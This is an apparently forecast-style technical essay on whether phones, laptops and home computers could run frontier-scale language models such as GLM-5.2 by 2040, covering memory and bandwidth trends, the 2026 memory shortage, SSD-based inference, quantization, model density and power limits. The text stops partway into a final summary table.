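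Memory has grown slowly in most consumer devices. The table compares high-end products from 2016 with recent ones, using published specifications and, for Apple's phones, reports from people who have examined them.

| Device | Memory in 2016 | Memory in 2025 or 2026 | Growth in memory | Growth in bandwidth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Apple phone (iPhone 7 Plus, iPhone 17 Pro) | 3 GB | 12 GB | 4-fold | about 3-fold |
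| Largest MacBook Pro | 16 GB | 128 GB | 8-fold | 18-fold |
| Cheapest MacBook Air | 8 GB | 16 GB | 2-fold | |
| Gaming card (GTX 1080, RTX 5090) | 8 GB | 32 GB | 4-fold | 5.6-fold |

Memory capacity in phones and gaming cards has doubled about every four and a half years. In a 2024 forecast, the research firm Omdia expected nearly the same pace to continue, with average memory in high-performance phones rising from 7.02 GB in 2023 to 15.22 GB in 2028, according to Asia Business Daily's *Samsung Electronics Mass-produces Industry-thinnest LPDDR5X DRAM*.

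The large MacBook Pro did better, but much of its gain in bandwidth came from one design change in 2021, when Apple gave its top laptop chips a far wider connection to memory, similar to a graphics card's. Other makers can copy this, but Apple can't repeat it many times, because a wider connection needs more memory chips and more space around the edge of the processor.

### The shortage of 2026

AI companies have bought so much memory that makers of consumer devices now compete with data centres for it. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* reports that HBM and advanced packaging were the bottlenecks on AI chip production in 2025. Micron has said that HBM takes about three times as much manufacturing capacity per bit as DDR5, so every extra gigabyte of HBM displaces about three gigabytes of other memory. Data centres are also starting to use the low-power memory found in phones. Anjam, Yarlagadda and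 colleagues, from Micron and Meta, describe one type, LPDDR5X, as a way to save power in servers.

In December 2025 Micron announced that it would stop selling memory to consumers under its Crucial brand. In February 2026 the research firm Gartner forecast that the combined price of DRAM and solid-state drives would rise 130 per cent by the end of the year. It expected prices to rise 17 per cent for PCs and 13 per cent for phones, and shipments to fall about 10 per cent for PCs and 8 per cent for phones.

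In the summer of 2026, a reader commenting on vforno's *Getting GLM 5.2 running on my slow computer* reported that the price of 32 GB of ordinary desktop memory had risen from $399 to $475 while it was in their online basket. A similar kit cost about $100 in mid-2025. The 377 GB that GLM-5.2 needs would cost about $5,600 at $475 per 32 GB, compared with about $1,200 at the 2025 price.

Forecasts made in the past year put the end of the shortage in 2027 or later. Micron said in December 2025 that it expected supply to remain tight beyond 2026 and planned to start production at its new Idaho factory in mid-2027. Intel's chief executive, Lip-Bu Tan, said in February 2026 that there would be no relief until 2028.

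The shortage will probably limit memory in phones and laptops for a few years, since manufacturers may keep the same amount or even reduce it in cheaper devices. It is weak evidence about prices in 2040, because memory makers have often responded to high prices by building too many factories. Prices fell sharply after the shortage of 2017 and 2018. The slow improvement in DRAM density is a longer-lasting obstacle.

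### Running a model from a solid-state drive

Solid-state drives are much cheaper per gigabyte than DRAM, and many laptops already have one large enough for GLM-5.2. *Colibrì proof-of-concept gains frontier-level 1.5-TB AI model* (Ferreira, July 2026) describes free software that runs the model on a computer with 25 GB of memory. The 1.5 TB in the title is the model's size at 16 bits, but the software, Colibrì, uses a 4-bit version of about 370 GB.

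Colibrì takes advantage of the mixture-of-experts design. About 17 billion parameters, including those for attention, are needed for every token, so Colibrì keeps them in memory, where they take up 9.9 GB. The other weights are experts of about 19 MB each, which stay on the drive until the router picks them. Colibrì then reads them into memory and keeps recently used ones there in case the next token needs them.

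If none of the chosen experts is already in memory, each token requires:

- data from the drive = 75 layers × 8 experts × 19 MB ≈ 11.4 GB

A fast drive that reads 14 GB a second would need 0.8 seconds for each token, which limits the computer to about 1.2 tokens a second. A previous-generation drive, which reads about 7 GB a second, would limit it to 0.6. The arithmetic is a much smaller obstacle, since a laptop processor can do 80 billion operations in well under a second.

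vforno, who wrote Colibrì, got about 0.1 tokens a second on a 12-core laptop. At ten seconds per token, the drive was supplying at most about 1.1 GB a second. The program apparently reached the drive through a virtual disk inside Windows, which may explain why it was so slow. Other users have run the same model with faster storage or more memory:

| Set-up | Where the experts are | Tokens per second | Time to write 50,000 tokens |
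|---|---|---|---|
| vforno's laptop, 25 GB of memory | Solid-state drive | 0.1 | 5.8 days |
| PC with a 16 GB graphics card and 30 GB of memory | Previous-generation fast drive | 0.4 | 35 hours |
| Workstation with an RTX 5090 and 384 GB of memory | Mostly system memory | 4.2 | 3.3 hours |

The second result comes from *GLM 5.2 ds4 gguf*, which uses a different program. The third comes from SlavikF's *Performance report UD-Q3_K_XL on RTX 5090 + 384GB DDR5*, with weights of about 3 bits each. The last column uses the number of tokens GLM-5.3 writes for one task on Z.ai's coding benchmark. The workstation also read its prompt at only 15 tokens a second, so a 10,000-token prompt would take about eleven minutes.

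Extra memory helps because it can hold more experts. Sleeping Robots' *Running a 744B Model on Strix Halo with Colibri* describes a trial on a computer with 128 GB of memory, enough for about 30 per cent of the experts. But to reach ten tokens a second with a 14 GB/s drive, the computer could read only 1.4 GB from the drive for each token, so 88 per cent of the experts each token uses would have to be in memory already. If the model used all its experts equally often, that would take about 325 GB of memory. Some experts are probably used more often than others, which would reduce the requirement.

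Speculative decoding doesn't help much either, because most guessed tokens need different experts from the drive. Reading from a drive also uses more energy. A fast drive draws perhaps 8 W at full speed, or roughly 70 picojoules per bit, so reading the experts for one token would take about 6 joules.

Colibrì can also run GLM-5.3, which is much closer to the frontier. *GLM-5.3 for colibrì (int4-gs64)* lists 419 GB of files, total memory use of about 13.6 GB and experts of 21.2 MB each, so generating each token can require reading up to 12.7 GB from the drive. A laptop can therefore already run a very capable model, but slowly. At one token a second, it could write about 29,000 tokens overnight, enough for a long report but only about half of a typical coding task.

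A phone would be slower still. At 4 GB a second, reading from its flash storage would take nearly three seconds for each GLM-5.2 token. The 9.9 GB that must stay in memory would also fill most of a phone's 12 GB.

### New memory for phones

Phone makers will soon have memory that uses less energy per bit. LPDDR6, the successor to LPDDR5X, is meant to use 20 to 30 per cent less power, according to Power Systems Design. Each channel should carry about 28.5 GB/s at first and up to 38.4 GB/s later, so a phone with four channels would get 114 to 154 GB/s. Samsung and SK hynix presented LPDDR6 chips at a conference in early 2026 (SemiAnalysis, *ISSCC 2026*, 2026).

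Samsung is also developing LPW DRAM, which stacks low-power memory chips and gives them many more connections. TrendForce reports that Samsung's datasheet lists a bandwidth of 204.8 GB/s and energy use of 1.87 picojoules, presumably per bit. Samsung's Song Jae-hyuk said in February 2025 that the first mobile products with this memory would arrive in 2028, according to TweakTown's *Samsung to launch next-gen LPW DRAM for on-device AI in 2028* (2025). SK hynix has a similar design, called Vertical Fan-Out.

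The table shows what each type would mean for a phone that could somehow hold GLM-5.2:

| Memory | Bandwidth | Energy per bit | Energy to read 20 GB | Limit from bandwidth | Limit from 4 W, with arithmetic |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LPDDR5X | 77 to 85 GB/s | about 5 pJ | 0.8 J | 4 tokens/s | 5 tokens/s |
| LPDDR6, four channels | 114 to 154 GB/s | 3.5 to 4 pJ | 0.6 J | 6 to 8 tokens/s | 6 tokens/s |
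| LPW DRAM | 205 GB/s | 1.9 pJ | 0.3 J | 10 tokens/s | 11 tokens/s |

LPW DRAM would therefore just meet the target of ten tokens a second if the phone's processor matched the H100's efficiency and the rest of the phone used very little power. Those assumptions are optimistic, but engineers seem likely to be able to solve most of the energy and bandwidth problems within a few years. Memory that does simple arithmetic could also help. Samsung's version tripled the speed of an 8-billion-parameter model to 81 tokens a second, according to Financial News (2026).

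None of these designs solves the problem of capacity, because stacking DRAM saves space without making each gigabyte much cheaper.

### Flash with high bandwidth

Flash could provide the capacity, because it stores far more bits than DRAM in the same area. Ordinary drives are slow partly because a few chips share a narrow connection. High-bandwidth flash stacks the chips, as HBM does, and reads many parts of them at once.

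Sandisk announced this kind of memory in February 2025 and agreed with SK hynix that August to develop a common standard. For its first design, Sandisk is aiming for 512 GB per stack and a read speed of 1.6 TB/s. It planned to supply samples in the second half of 2026 and expected the first AI devices using the memory in early 2027.

A single stack with those specifications could hold GLM-5.2 at 4 bits and read its active weights 80 times a second. Flash takes longer than DRAM to start each read, perhaps ten microseconds, and reads of a layer's experts can't start until the model reaches that layer. But 75 such delays add less than a millisecond per token, which hardly matters at ten tokens a second.

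Flash wears out when it is rewritten many times, so the key-value cache would have to stay in DRAM. Wear matters little for the weights, which change only when the owner installs a new model. The energy flash uses per bit is a bigger uncertainty. To generate ten tokens a second on 4 W, a phone would need flash that used less than about 2.2 picojoules per bit, while a laptop with 60 W could use flash that needed more than ten times as much.

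Laptops and small desktops could therefore plausibly get high-bandwidth flash during the 2030s. Data centres will probably buy most of the early supply, and how soon it reaches consumers will depend on the price.

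## How much smaller can a model get without losing ability?

Memory in phones and laptops is growing slowly, so a frontier-class model will fit on them only if it needs much less memory than today's models do. Developers can store each parameter of an existing model in fewer bits, or train a new model that does as much with fewer parameters.

### Fewer bits per parameter

Rounding a model to 8 bits barely reduces its ability, rounding to 4 bits usually reduces it a little, and rounding to 2 bits usually ruins it. Zhou, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *Quantization Degradation in Large Language Models*, measured the losses in more than 800 tests. They subtracted the score that random guessing would earn, then calculated how much of the original model's remaining score the rounded version kept. The table shows the results for five sizes of Qwen3 rounded with GPTQ, a common method that compensates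 for each rounding error by adjusting the weights not yet rounded.

| Bits per weight | 0.6 billion parameters | 1.7 billion | 4 billion | 8 billion | 14 billion |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | about 100% | about 100% | about 100% | about 100% | about 100% |
| 4 | 71% | 81% | 95% | 96% | 98% |
| 3 | 31% | 44% | 72% | 81% | 88% |
| 2 | 6% | 4% | 3% | 2% | 8% |

Larger models lose less ability at 4 and 3 bits. Zhou and colleagues cite an earlier test at 3 bits in which the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 fell from 74 to 59 per cent, while the 70-billion version fell only from 79 to 77. GLM-5.2 is more than fifty times the size of the largest model in the table, so it might lose very little at 3 bits. Storing it at 3 bits would take about 282 GB instead of 377 GB. Even at 2 bits it would need 188 GB, too much for a laptop with 128 GB.

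The rounding method also makes a big difference at 3 bits. Qwen3-8B kept 38 per cent of its score with plain rounding and 91 per cent with SpQR, which stores the most sensitive weights at higher precision. Scores for knowledge and reasoning fell more than those for common sense.

Quantizing to 4 bits can cause large losses in particular models and subjects even when the average loss is small. *The Effect of Quantization on Clinical Benchmarks* (2026) reports losses of 0 to 19.7 per cent on medical multiple-choice tests, with no clear relation to model size. BioMistral-7B, a model trained specifically for medicine, lost the most.

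A chip can do all its arithmetic at 4 bits only if the intermediate results, as well as the weights, are in that format, and this reduces accuracy further. With both at 4 bits, three models of 7 or 8 billion parameters kept 86 to 97 per cent of their accuracy, according to *Benchmarking Post-Training Quantization of Large Language Models under Microscaling Floating Point Formats* (2026).

Storing weights at 2 bits, which allows each weight only four values, damages a model in a different way than storing them at 4 bits. Zhou, Cao and colleagues found in *From Signal Degradation to Computation Collapse* (2026) that a 4-bit model still does the right calculations, with small errors that build up from layer to layer. In a 2-bit model, important components stop working in the early layers, and repairs without retraining don't help.

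Codebooks avoid much of this loss. The software replaces each small group of weights with the closest match from a shared list, rather than rounding the weights one by one. At 2 bits per weight, a group of eight weights has 16 bits, enough to choose from 65,536 patterns. *Beyond 4 bits* (Sukthanker, Grazzi and colleagues, 2026) combined codebooks with a short round of training in which the 2-bit model learned to imitate the original. Phi-4-mini, a 3.8-billion-parameter model, then scored 63.8 per cent on question answering, compared with 71.0 before rounding and about 29 for random guessing. By Zhou and colleagues' measure, it kept 83 per cent of its ability.

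The results varied more between models on tasks where the model writes out its answer, such as reasoning and coding problems. At 2 bits with codebooks, Phi-4-mini kept about half of its score and Llama 3.1 8B kept 62 per cent, but a Qwen3 mixture of experts with 30 billion parameters lost nothing on average. That is only one model, but it suggests that large mixtures of experts might lose less ability from 2-bit rounding than small dense models.

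### Why heavily trained models may be harder to round

*Low-Bit Quantization Favors Undertrained LLMs* (2024) studied more than 1,500 models with rounded weights and concluded that rounding does more harm the longer a model has trained. A plausible reason is that longer training leaves a model with less spare capacity and makes it rely more on fine differences between its weights, which rounding erases. Long training is one of the main ways to improve a small model, so this would make it harder to run capable models on consumer devices.

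In *Training Dynamics Impact Post-Training Quantization Robustness* (2025), Catalan-Tatjer, Ajroldi and Geiping traced most of the problem to the end of training instead. Developers usually finish training by lowering the learning rate, which controls how far each step moves the weights. Rounding the weights of the open model SmolLM3 caused about the same error throughout some 10 trillion tokens of training at a constant rate, then much more as the rate fell. In smaller experiments, models trained on between about 10 and 100 billion tokens ended up with similar rounding errors.

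Catalan-Tatjer and colleagues suggest that the small steps at the end of training leave the weights at values where slight changes do more harm. They reduced the damage from rounding by keeping the learning rate higher or by averaging several versions of a model. Developers can therefore probably train a model for a long time and still round its weights without losing much ability.

Developers can also apply the rounding during training, as Moonshot AI did with Kimi K3. But a model released at 4 bits already includes the easy reduction in memory. Going from 4 bits to 2 would only halve the memory it needs, so rounding alone can't make a model with several hundred billion parameters fit in a phone's memory.

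### Getting more from fewer parameters

The simplest way to improve a small model is to train it for longer on better data. Meta trained the first Llama on 1.4 trillion tokens and Llama 3 on 15 trillion. A standard formula for a model's loss, the error in its predictions, shows where this approach runs out:

- loss = a ÷ N^α + b ÷ D^β

N is the number of parameters and D the number of training tokens, while a, b, α and β are constants that researchers fit to experiments. More training shrinks the second term towards zero but doesn't change the first, which is larger for smaller models. Developers can get below the limit set by the first term only by changing the constants, with better data, a better design or a better training method. The formula may even overstate the benefit of long training. *LLMs as Noisy Channels* notes recent experiments in which models got worse when developers trained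 them for too long.

Distillation trains a small model on a larger model's output, which is better training material than ordinary text. The larger model can write example answers or supply its probabilities for every possible next token. If it gives "Paris" a 70 per cent chance and "Lyon" 10 per cent, the small model learns something about both cities from one example.

Good small models often come from distillation, as Meta's Muse Glimmer did, but distillation doesn't guarantee more ability per parameter. In *Densing Law of LLMs* (2024), Xiao, Cai and colleagues compared several compressed models with the larger models they came from. Only Gemma 2 9B had more ability per parameter than its larger original. They thought the others might not have been trained enough. Distillation also needs a larger model to learn from, so small distilled models tend to lag behind the frontier.

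A mixture of experts does nothing for a device that is short of space, because the device still has to store all the parameters.

### The densing law

Xiao and colleagues also tried to measure how fast ability per parameter is growing. They trained six small reference models, with 5 million to 800 million parameters, and fitted a curve that predicts loss from size and training data. A second curve, fitted to stronger models, converts loss into benchmark scores. Together the curves give an effective parameter size for any other model, which is the number of parameters a reference model would need to match its score after training on 1 trillion tokens. Then:

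- density = effective parameter size ÷ actual parameter size

A model with 4 billion parameters that scores as well as a 12-billion-parameter reference model has a density of 3. The first Llama, from February 2023, had a density below 0.1, and the densest models of 2024 reached about 3. The scores came from five benchmarks of general knowledge, logic, mathematics and programming.

The 2024 version of the "Densing Law" study covered 29 open models and found that the highest density doubled every 3.3 months. *Nature Machine Intelligence* published an updated version in November 2025. It covers 51 models released between February 2023 and April 2025 and gives a doubling time of 3.5 months, according to Tsinghua University's *Sun Maosong's team proposes "Densing Law"*. At that pace, a new model needs half the parameters to match one from 3.5 months earlier.

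The trend can't last until 2040. At one halving every 3.5 months, forty halvings would take less than twelve years and reduce a trillion parameters to less than one. The projection becomes implausible much sooner, because by the end of 2029 a model with 800 million parameters would have to match one that has a trillion today.

Some of the past growth in density also came from gains that are hard to repeat. Xiao and colleagues attribute most of the growth to more and better training data. They compare every model with a reference model trained on 1 trillion tokens, so a model trained on 15 trillion gets a higher density partly because it trained for longer. Another tenfold increase in good text would be difficult, though developers can generate synthetic data.

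Benchmarks are public, so their questions and answers can end up in training data, which may have inflated the scores too. Xiao and colleagues tested only base models, before fine-tuning, partly to limit this problem, but they acknowledge that many developers now add fine-tuning data earlier. *The Contamination Paradox* describes good evidence that leaked questions raise scores, but also a 2025 finding that they have little effect on models trained for as long as frontier models usually are. Leaks therefore probably explain only part of the trend. Developers can also tune models for a benchmark without seeing its questions.

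Ability per parameter is rising fast. On the Artificial Analysis index, Qwen3.8 27B nearly matched GLM-5.2, a far larger model released only two months earlier. But an old benchmark can make a small model look closer to the frontier than it is.

### Frontier models shrank, then grew again

The largest developers have already shrunk their models once. According to Epoch AI, frontier models grew from 117 million parameters with GPT-1 to 175 billion with GPT-3 and about 1.8 trillion with GPT-4 in March 2023. Had that growth continued, the largest models would have had close to 10 trillion parameters by the end of 2024. Instead, Epoch AI estimated that GPT-4o had about 200 billion and Claude 3.5 Sonnet about 400 billion, although both were better than GPT-4.

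The estimate of GPT-4o's size is based on its speed and price. OpenAI served GPT-4o at 100 to 150 tokens a second for $10 per million tokens. The original GPT-4 cost $60 per million tokens, and GPT-4 Turbo, which was faster than the original, reached at most about 55 tokens a second. Epoch AI judged that a model as fast and cheap as GPT-4o was probably about an eighth of GPT-4's size, though the estimate could be wrong by a factor of two.

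Several changes made smaller models attractive at the same time. Demand for ChatGPT made serving costs much more important, so training a smaller model for longer became worthwhile. New research had also shown that earlier models were too large for the data they were trained on. Laboratories used distillation and synthetic data, and they needed fast models for long reasoning. Laboratories could correct the oversizing only once, and Epoch AI expected sizes to rise again. It gave an 80 per cent chance that most next-generation models would have more parameters than GPT-4.

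Sizes have since risen, at least for open models:

| Largest open-weight models | Year | Parameters | Active parameters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 405B | 2024 | 405 billion | 405 billion |
| DeepSeek V3 | 2024 | 671 billion | 37 billion |
| Kimi K2 | 2025 | 1 trillion | 32 billion |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 2026 | 1.6 trillion | 49 billion |
| Kimi K3 | 2026 | 2.8 trillion | 104 billion |

In two years, the largest open model grew sevenfold, while the number of parameters it uses for each token fell to a quarter. A home computer would therefore have to read less data for each token but store much more.

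Closed models have probably grown too, although the estimates are poor. Bojie Li's *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* puts GPT-5 at about 2 trillion parameters, less than half its estimate for GPT-5.5. Another method tests how well a model has memorised popular texts, but it gives only a minimum size, which can be far below the true one. *Inferring the Size of Large Language Models From Popular Text Memorization* (2026) gives a minimum of 143 billion parameters for a Mistral model that has 675 billion.

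Companies have strong reasons to keep models small, because every extra parameter makes a model more expensive to serve. Yet they are building multi-trillion-parameter models, which suggests that size still has benefits that better training can't yet provide. One of those benefits is that larger models hold more knowledge.

### How many facts fit in a parameter

A model can work out an answer to a mathematics problem, but it has to store or look up the year a particular bridge opened.

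In *Physics of Language Models*, Allen-Zhu and Li (2024) measured how much a model can store by training small models on biographies of invented people. The details were random, so the amount of information in them was known exactly. A birth date chosen from 67,200 possibilities, for example, contains about 16 bits. Models of many sizes and designs stored about 2 bits per parameter when trained on each fact 1,000 times, and about 1 bit when trained on each fact only 100 times.

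Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025), in *How much do language models memorize?*, found a higher limit of about 3.6 bits per parameter. They trained models on random strings of tokens, which have no pattern to learn, and measured how much each model could compress the strings. Their figure counts everything a model memorises, while Allen-Zhu and Li counted facts that a model could use to answer questions. Doubling the precision from 16 to 32 bits raised the capacity only from 3.5 to 3.8 bits per parameter.

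Allen-Zhu and Li calculate that, at two bits per parameter, a model with 7 billion parameters could store 14 billion bits, which they estimate is more than the facts in English Wikipedia and all English textbooks combined. Real models of that size store far less, because most facts appear only a few times in their training data, among a great deal of useless text. In one experiment, seven useless tokens for every useful one cut the storage of useful facts by a factor of 20. Marking the useful text with its source reduced the loss to a factor of two, because the model learned which text was useful. Small models could therefore store considerably more knowledge if developers chose and labelled the data better.

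Mixtures of experts store almost as much knowledge as dense models of the same total size. With 32 experts, Allen-Zhu and Li's models used only 8.8 per cent of their parameters for each token, but their capacity fell by a factor of only 1.3. The facts are spread across all the experts, so a developer can't discard rarely used experts without losing knowledge.

Rounding a model's parameters can also destroy facts. Allen-Zhu and Li found no loss at 8 bits per parameter, but at 4 bits the capacity fell from 2 bits of knowledge per parameter to 0.7. By that measure, an 8-bit model would hold about 40 per cent more facts than a 4-bit model with twice as many parameters, which takes up the same memory. The test used models filled to capacity and an early rounding method, so it probably overstates the loss in current 4-bit models.

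Training a model at low precision from the start doesn't reliably solve this. In *Linger and Lose*, Paudel and Sheshappanavar (2026) trained small models whose weights were mostly limited to minus one, zero and one. The models with 50 million parameters kept only 6 per cent of the factual capacity of ordinary 16-bit ones. Models half that size kept 9 per cent, although their perplexity, the usual measure of prediction quality, was only 1.6 times worse. A developer who checked only perplexity could miss most of the loss.

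The models had learned many of the facts and then lost them as the learning rate fell. With a different schedule, capacity at 50 million parameters rose 4.3-fold, to about a quarter of the 16-bit figure. These models are more than ten thousand times smaller than GLM-5.2, so the percentages may not apply to it, but the warning about relying on the usual measure probably does.

### Testing rare facts in real models

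Bojie Li's probes test stored knowledge in models in actual use. The test has 1,400 questions in seven tiers of 200, from facts that nearly every model gets right to very obscure ones. Some questions ask when a university or museum was founded, and others ask for a computer scientist's field and one of their papers or systems. Six models, from one with half a billion parameters up to Gemini 3.1 Pro, define the tiers. A question's tier depends on the smallest of these models that can answer it, and the top tier contains the questions that none of them could answer.

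Li tested 93 open-weight models with between 135 million and 1.6 trillion parameters. Scores rose by about 15.9 percentage points for every tenfold increase in size, and size alone explained 91 per cent of the variation. The fitted line implies the following scores:

| Parameters | Example of that size | Questions answered |
|---|---|---|
| 4 billion | A phone model | 34% |
| 27 billion | Qwen3.8 27B | 47% |
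| 753 billion | GLM-5.2 | 70% |
| 5 trillion | A large closed model | 83% |

For mixture-of-experts models, total parameters predicted the scores better than active parameters did, which agrees with Allen-Zhu and Li's experiment. This comparison may exaggerate the difference, because most of the models tested had similar numbers of active parameters.

Li then checked whether newer models score higher on factual knowledge than older ones of the same size. If the densing law applied to facts, scores would rise by 1.29 points a month at a fixed size. Across 100 open models released between September 2023 and June 2026, they rose by 0.13 points a month, which is not clearly different from zero (95 per cent range −0.04 to 0.33). Over a similar period, scores on the science questions of GPQA Diamond rose by about 2 points a month at a fixed size, while scores on SimpleQA, a set of short factual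 questions, rose by only 0.03.

Two outside researchers reanalysed the first version of the paper, from April 2026, and upheld this result. They allowed for differences between developers and between model families, and tried several ways of scoring. In every case, the change over time was at most 0.4 points a month in either direction.

The paper's size estimates did not hold up as well. The first version deducted points for wrong answers, but contrary to the paper's description, its code kept a model's score on each tier from falling below zero. Small models guess more often, so this floor hid much of their penalty and made each further point seem to require many more parameters. When two researchers corrected the scoring and removed 131 ambiguous or incorrect questions, their estimate for GPT-5.5 was about 1.5 trillion parameters, down from 9.7 trillion, with a 90 per cent range of 0.3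 to 8.3 trillion. Li has since dropped the penalty and removed 89 faulty questions, which gives the current estimate of 4.7 trillion.

The finding about time is much stronger evidence than the size estimates. It rules out rapid progress in storing facts, but not slow progress. A gain of 0.13 points a month is a tenth of what the densing law predicts, but it would still double the knowledge per parameter about every three years, a 28-fold gain over 14 years. There may be no real gain at all, since the first version of the paper found a slight decline. And if models can store only 2 to 4 bits per parameter, any gain would eventually have to stop.

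### Looking facts up instead

A device doesn't need to keep every fact in its model, because it can search for facts in stored text. English Wikipedia has about 4.5 billion words, and Allen-Zhu and Li estimate that English textbooks contain fewer than 16 billion more. At roughly six bytes a word, this text would take up about 120 GB, which fits in the flash storage of many phones. Flash is too slow to supply a large model's weights for every token, but a search reads only an index and a few pages. With an internet connection, the device can also search the web.

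Small models answer factual questions much better when they can use search. In the 2025 Search-R1 project, Bowen Jin and colleagues tested Qwen2.5 7B, a model with 7 billion parameters, on seven sets of factual questions. It answered about 18 per cent correctly from memory, about 30 per cent when software gave it relevant passages from Wikipedia, and about 43 per cent after they trained it to run its own searches.

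Small models do even better when the answer is easy to find. Also in 2025, Alan Dao and Dinh Bach Vu reported that Jan-nano, a 4-billion-parameter model trained to use search tools, scored 83.2 per cent on SimpleQA. OpenAI's GPT-4.5, a much larger model, scored 62.5 per cent from memory. SimpleQA is close to the best case for search, because each question has one short answer that is usually on the web.

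Large models regain their advantage when a question requires many searches. Zijian Chen and colleagues tested this in 2025 with BrowseComp-Plus, which gives every model the same collection of documents. With the same basic search engine, GPT-5 answered 55.9 per cent of the questions and a Search-R1 model answered 3.9 per cent. GPT-5 may have known some of the answers already, but most of the gap probably arose because it was better at planning searches and judging the results. The gap is probably smaller now because small models have since become much better at reasoning.

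A model also needs time to read search results. On a phone that sustains 2 trillion operations a second, a 4-billion-parameter model would take about 8 seconds to read 2,000 tokens, and a 27-billion-parameter model would take nearly a minute. Faster processors will fix this delay before new memory technology fixes the shortage of memory space.

Some knowledge is harder to replace with search. A programmer who has never heard of a method won't think to look it up, and a mathematician often solves a problem by noticing that it resembles an old one. A small model that can search likewise needs enough knowledge in its weights to recognise what is relevant, and nobody has measured well how many parameters that takes.

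Reasoning and stored facts therefore seem largely, but not completely, separable. A model with 30 to 100 billion parameters and good search could plausibly match the best models of December 2026 on most tasks well before 2040. Its weights would take up 15 to 50 GB at 4 bits per parameter. A 4-billion-parameter model might match them on short reasoning problems and simple factual questions, but is much less likely to do so on long, open-ended work. A model that has to match today's best without search will probably still need hundreds of billions of parameters.

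## What do the trends imply for phones, laptops and home computers by 2040?

How soon a device could run a given model depends on how far it falls short today and how fast it is improving. For each requirement, such as memory:

- gap = amount needed ÷ amount available
- years to close the gap = doubling time × log2(gap)

The logarithm is the number of doublings needed to close the gap. A device with an eighth of the memory it needs has a gap of 8, so it needs three doublings, which take 12 years if memory doubles every four years. The dates below are the calendar years in which the gap closes, counting from December 2026. Real products improve in jumps, so a date could be off by two or three years even if the growth rate is right.

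### Memory for the same model

At 4 bits per parameter, GLM-5.2 takes up 377 GB, and the hypothetical 5-trillion-parameter model would take up 2.5 TB. The memory of data-centre accelerators has doubled about every four years. At that rate, a device's memory would grow 11-fold by the end of 2040.

GLM-5.2 needs 2.9 times the memory of a 128 GB laptop. Closing that gap would take about 1.6 doublings of laptop memory, so a laptop of this class could hold the model in 2033. The larger model needs nearly 20 times the laptop's memory, which moves the date to 2044. A phone that has 16 GB today could not hold even GLM-5.2 until 2045. Rounding the model's weights to 2 bits would halve its size and save one doubling, but the phone would still just miss 2040, and such coarse rounding often damages a model.

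The four-year rate comes from data-centre chips, so the table also gives dates based on each device's own record since 2016.

| Device | Memory now | GLM-5.2 and 5-trillion model, doubling every 4 years | Doubling time since 2016 | GLM-5.2 and 5-trillion model, at that rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High-end phone | 16 GB | 2045 and 2056 | 4.5 years | 2047 and 2059 |
| Gaming card | 32 GB | 2041 and 2052 | 4.5 years | 2042 and 2055 |
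| Largest MacBook Pro | 128 GB | 2033 and 2044 | 3.3 years | 2032 and 2041 |
| Cheapest MacBook Air | 16 GB | 2045 and 2056 | about 10 years | 2072 and 2099 |
| Small AI desktop | 128 GB | 2033 and 2044 | too new to have a record | |

The phone and the gaming card lose one to three years. The large MacBook Pro gains some, but its growth rate is the least reliable of the four. Hugging Face lists three generations of Apple's top laptop chip, the M3 Max (November 2023), the M4 Max and the M5 Max (March 2026). All three have a maximum of 128 GB of memory, so all of the eightfold growth came before 2024. If Apple stayed at 128 GB until 2029 and then returned to its old pace, the dates would be 2034 and 2043.

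The MacBook Air's dates show that a forecast for laptops depends heavily on the laptop's price, though the dates themselves are unreliable because they rest on only one doubling. At the expensive end, the 512 GB Mac Studio can already hold GLM-5.2, and a successor could hold the 5-trillion-parameter model in 2036 if its memory doubled every four years.

Each year that the present shortage keeps device memory from growing delays these dates by a year. The key-value cache and the operating system also need memory, but they use so little compared with models this large that they add only a few months.

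### Bandwidth for the same model

Writing ten tokens a second with GLM-5.2 takes 200 GB/s of memory bandwidth, which every device in the table except the phone and the MacBook Air can already supply. A phone with 80 GB/s would need 2.5 times as much. Bandwidth in Apple's phones roughly tripled in nine years, doubling every 5.7 years, and at that rate the phone would reach 200 GB/s in 2034. Samsung's stacked LPW memory could get it there several years sooner if it reaches phones on schedule in 2028.

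The 5-trillion-parameter model needs about 1,000 GB/s of memory bandwidth if 200 billion of its parameters are active. The RTX 5090 already has that. Apple's top laptop chips went from 400 to 614 GB/s in 28 months, and at that pace they would reach 1,000 GB/s in 2029. The DGX Spark, with 273 GB/s, would take until 2034 if its bandwidth doubled about every four years.

Agents would need more than ten tokens a second. To generate the 50,000 tokens of a typical coding task in about eight minutes, a device would need to run at 100 tokens a second, which takes 2,000 GB/s of memory bandwidth with GLM-5.2. The laptop would reach that bandwidth in 2033, about when it could hold the model, but the phone would not reach it until the 2050s.

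### Heat and battery in a phone

Power is different, because a phone's power limit hardly grows. A phone has no fan, so it can lose heat only through its surface:

- heat lost = surface area × (surface temperature − air temperature) × about 10 W per square metre per degree

A large phone has about 0.027 square metres of surface. If its surface can reach 43 °C before it is uncomfortable to hold, the phone can lose about 5 W in a room at 25 °C. On a 35 °C day it can lose only about 2 W, and less in a hand or pocket. Better chips do not raise these limits, and neither does plugging the phone in, since charging also produces heat. Some gaming phones have small fans, which help, but most people won't want a fan in their phone.

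So all the improvement has to come from using less energy per token. GLM-5.2 at ten tokens a second would draw about 8.6 W, a little over twice the 4 W that a phone can sustain. If the energy per token halved every five years, a phone could sustain that speed in 2032. The five-year figure is a guess, and energy use would fall more slowly with LPDDR6 alone and faster with LPW memory. At the same guessed rate, a phone could run the 5-trillion-parameter model, which would draw about 43 W, in 2044.

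Batteries limit long tasks. A 5,000 mAh phone battery stores about 19 watt-hours, or 69,000 joules, so a phone drawing 4 W would empty it in under five hours. Qwen3.8 27B, which might soon fit on some phones, uses about 0.58 joules per token without speculative decoding. An average task from the Artificial Analysis index takes about 110,000 tokens, which would use 92 per cent of the battery and take more than four hours, not counting the energy for reading the input. Good speculative decoding could cut the energy use to about a third of a charge.

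Batteries improve slowly. At 5 per cent a year, a battery of the same size would store twice as much energy by 2040. A laptop's 100 watt-hour battery holds five times as much energy as the phone's, but at 60 W it would last only an hour and forty minutes. People who want an agent to work for hours will need to plug their laptops in.

Phones also process long prompts slowly. If arithmetic becomes 22 times as efficient by 2040, a phone running GLM-5.2 will take about 18 seconds to read 10,000 tokens instead of nearly seven minutes.

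### The requirement that takes longest

The table puts the three requirements together, using each device's own growth rate where one exists. "Yes" means the device already has enough.

| Device | Model | Memory | Bandwidth | Power |
|---|---|---|---|---|
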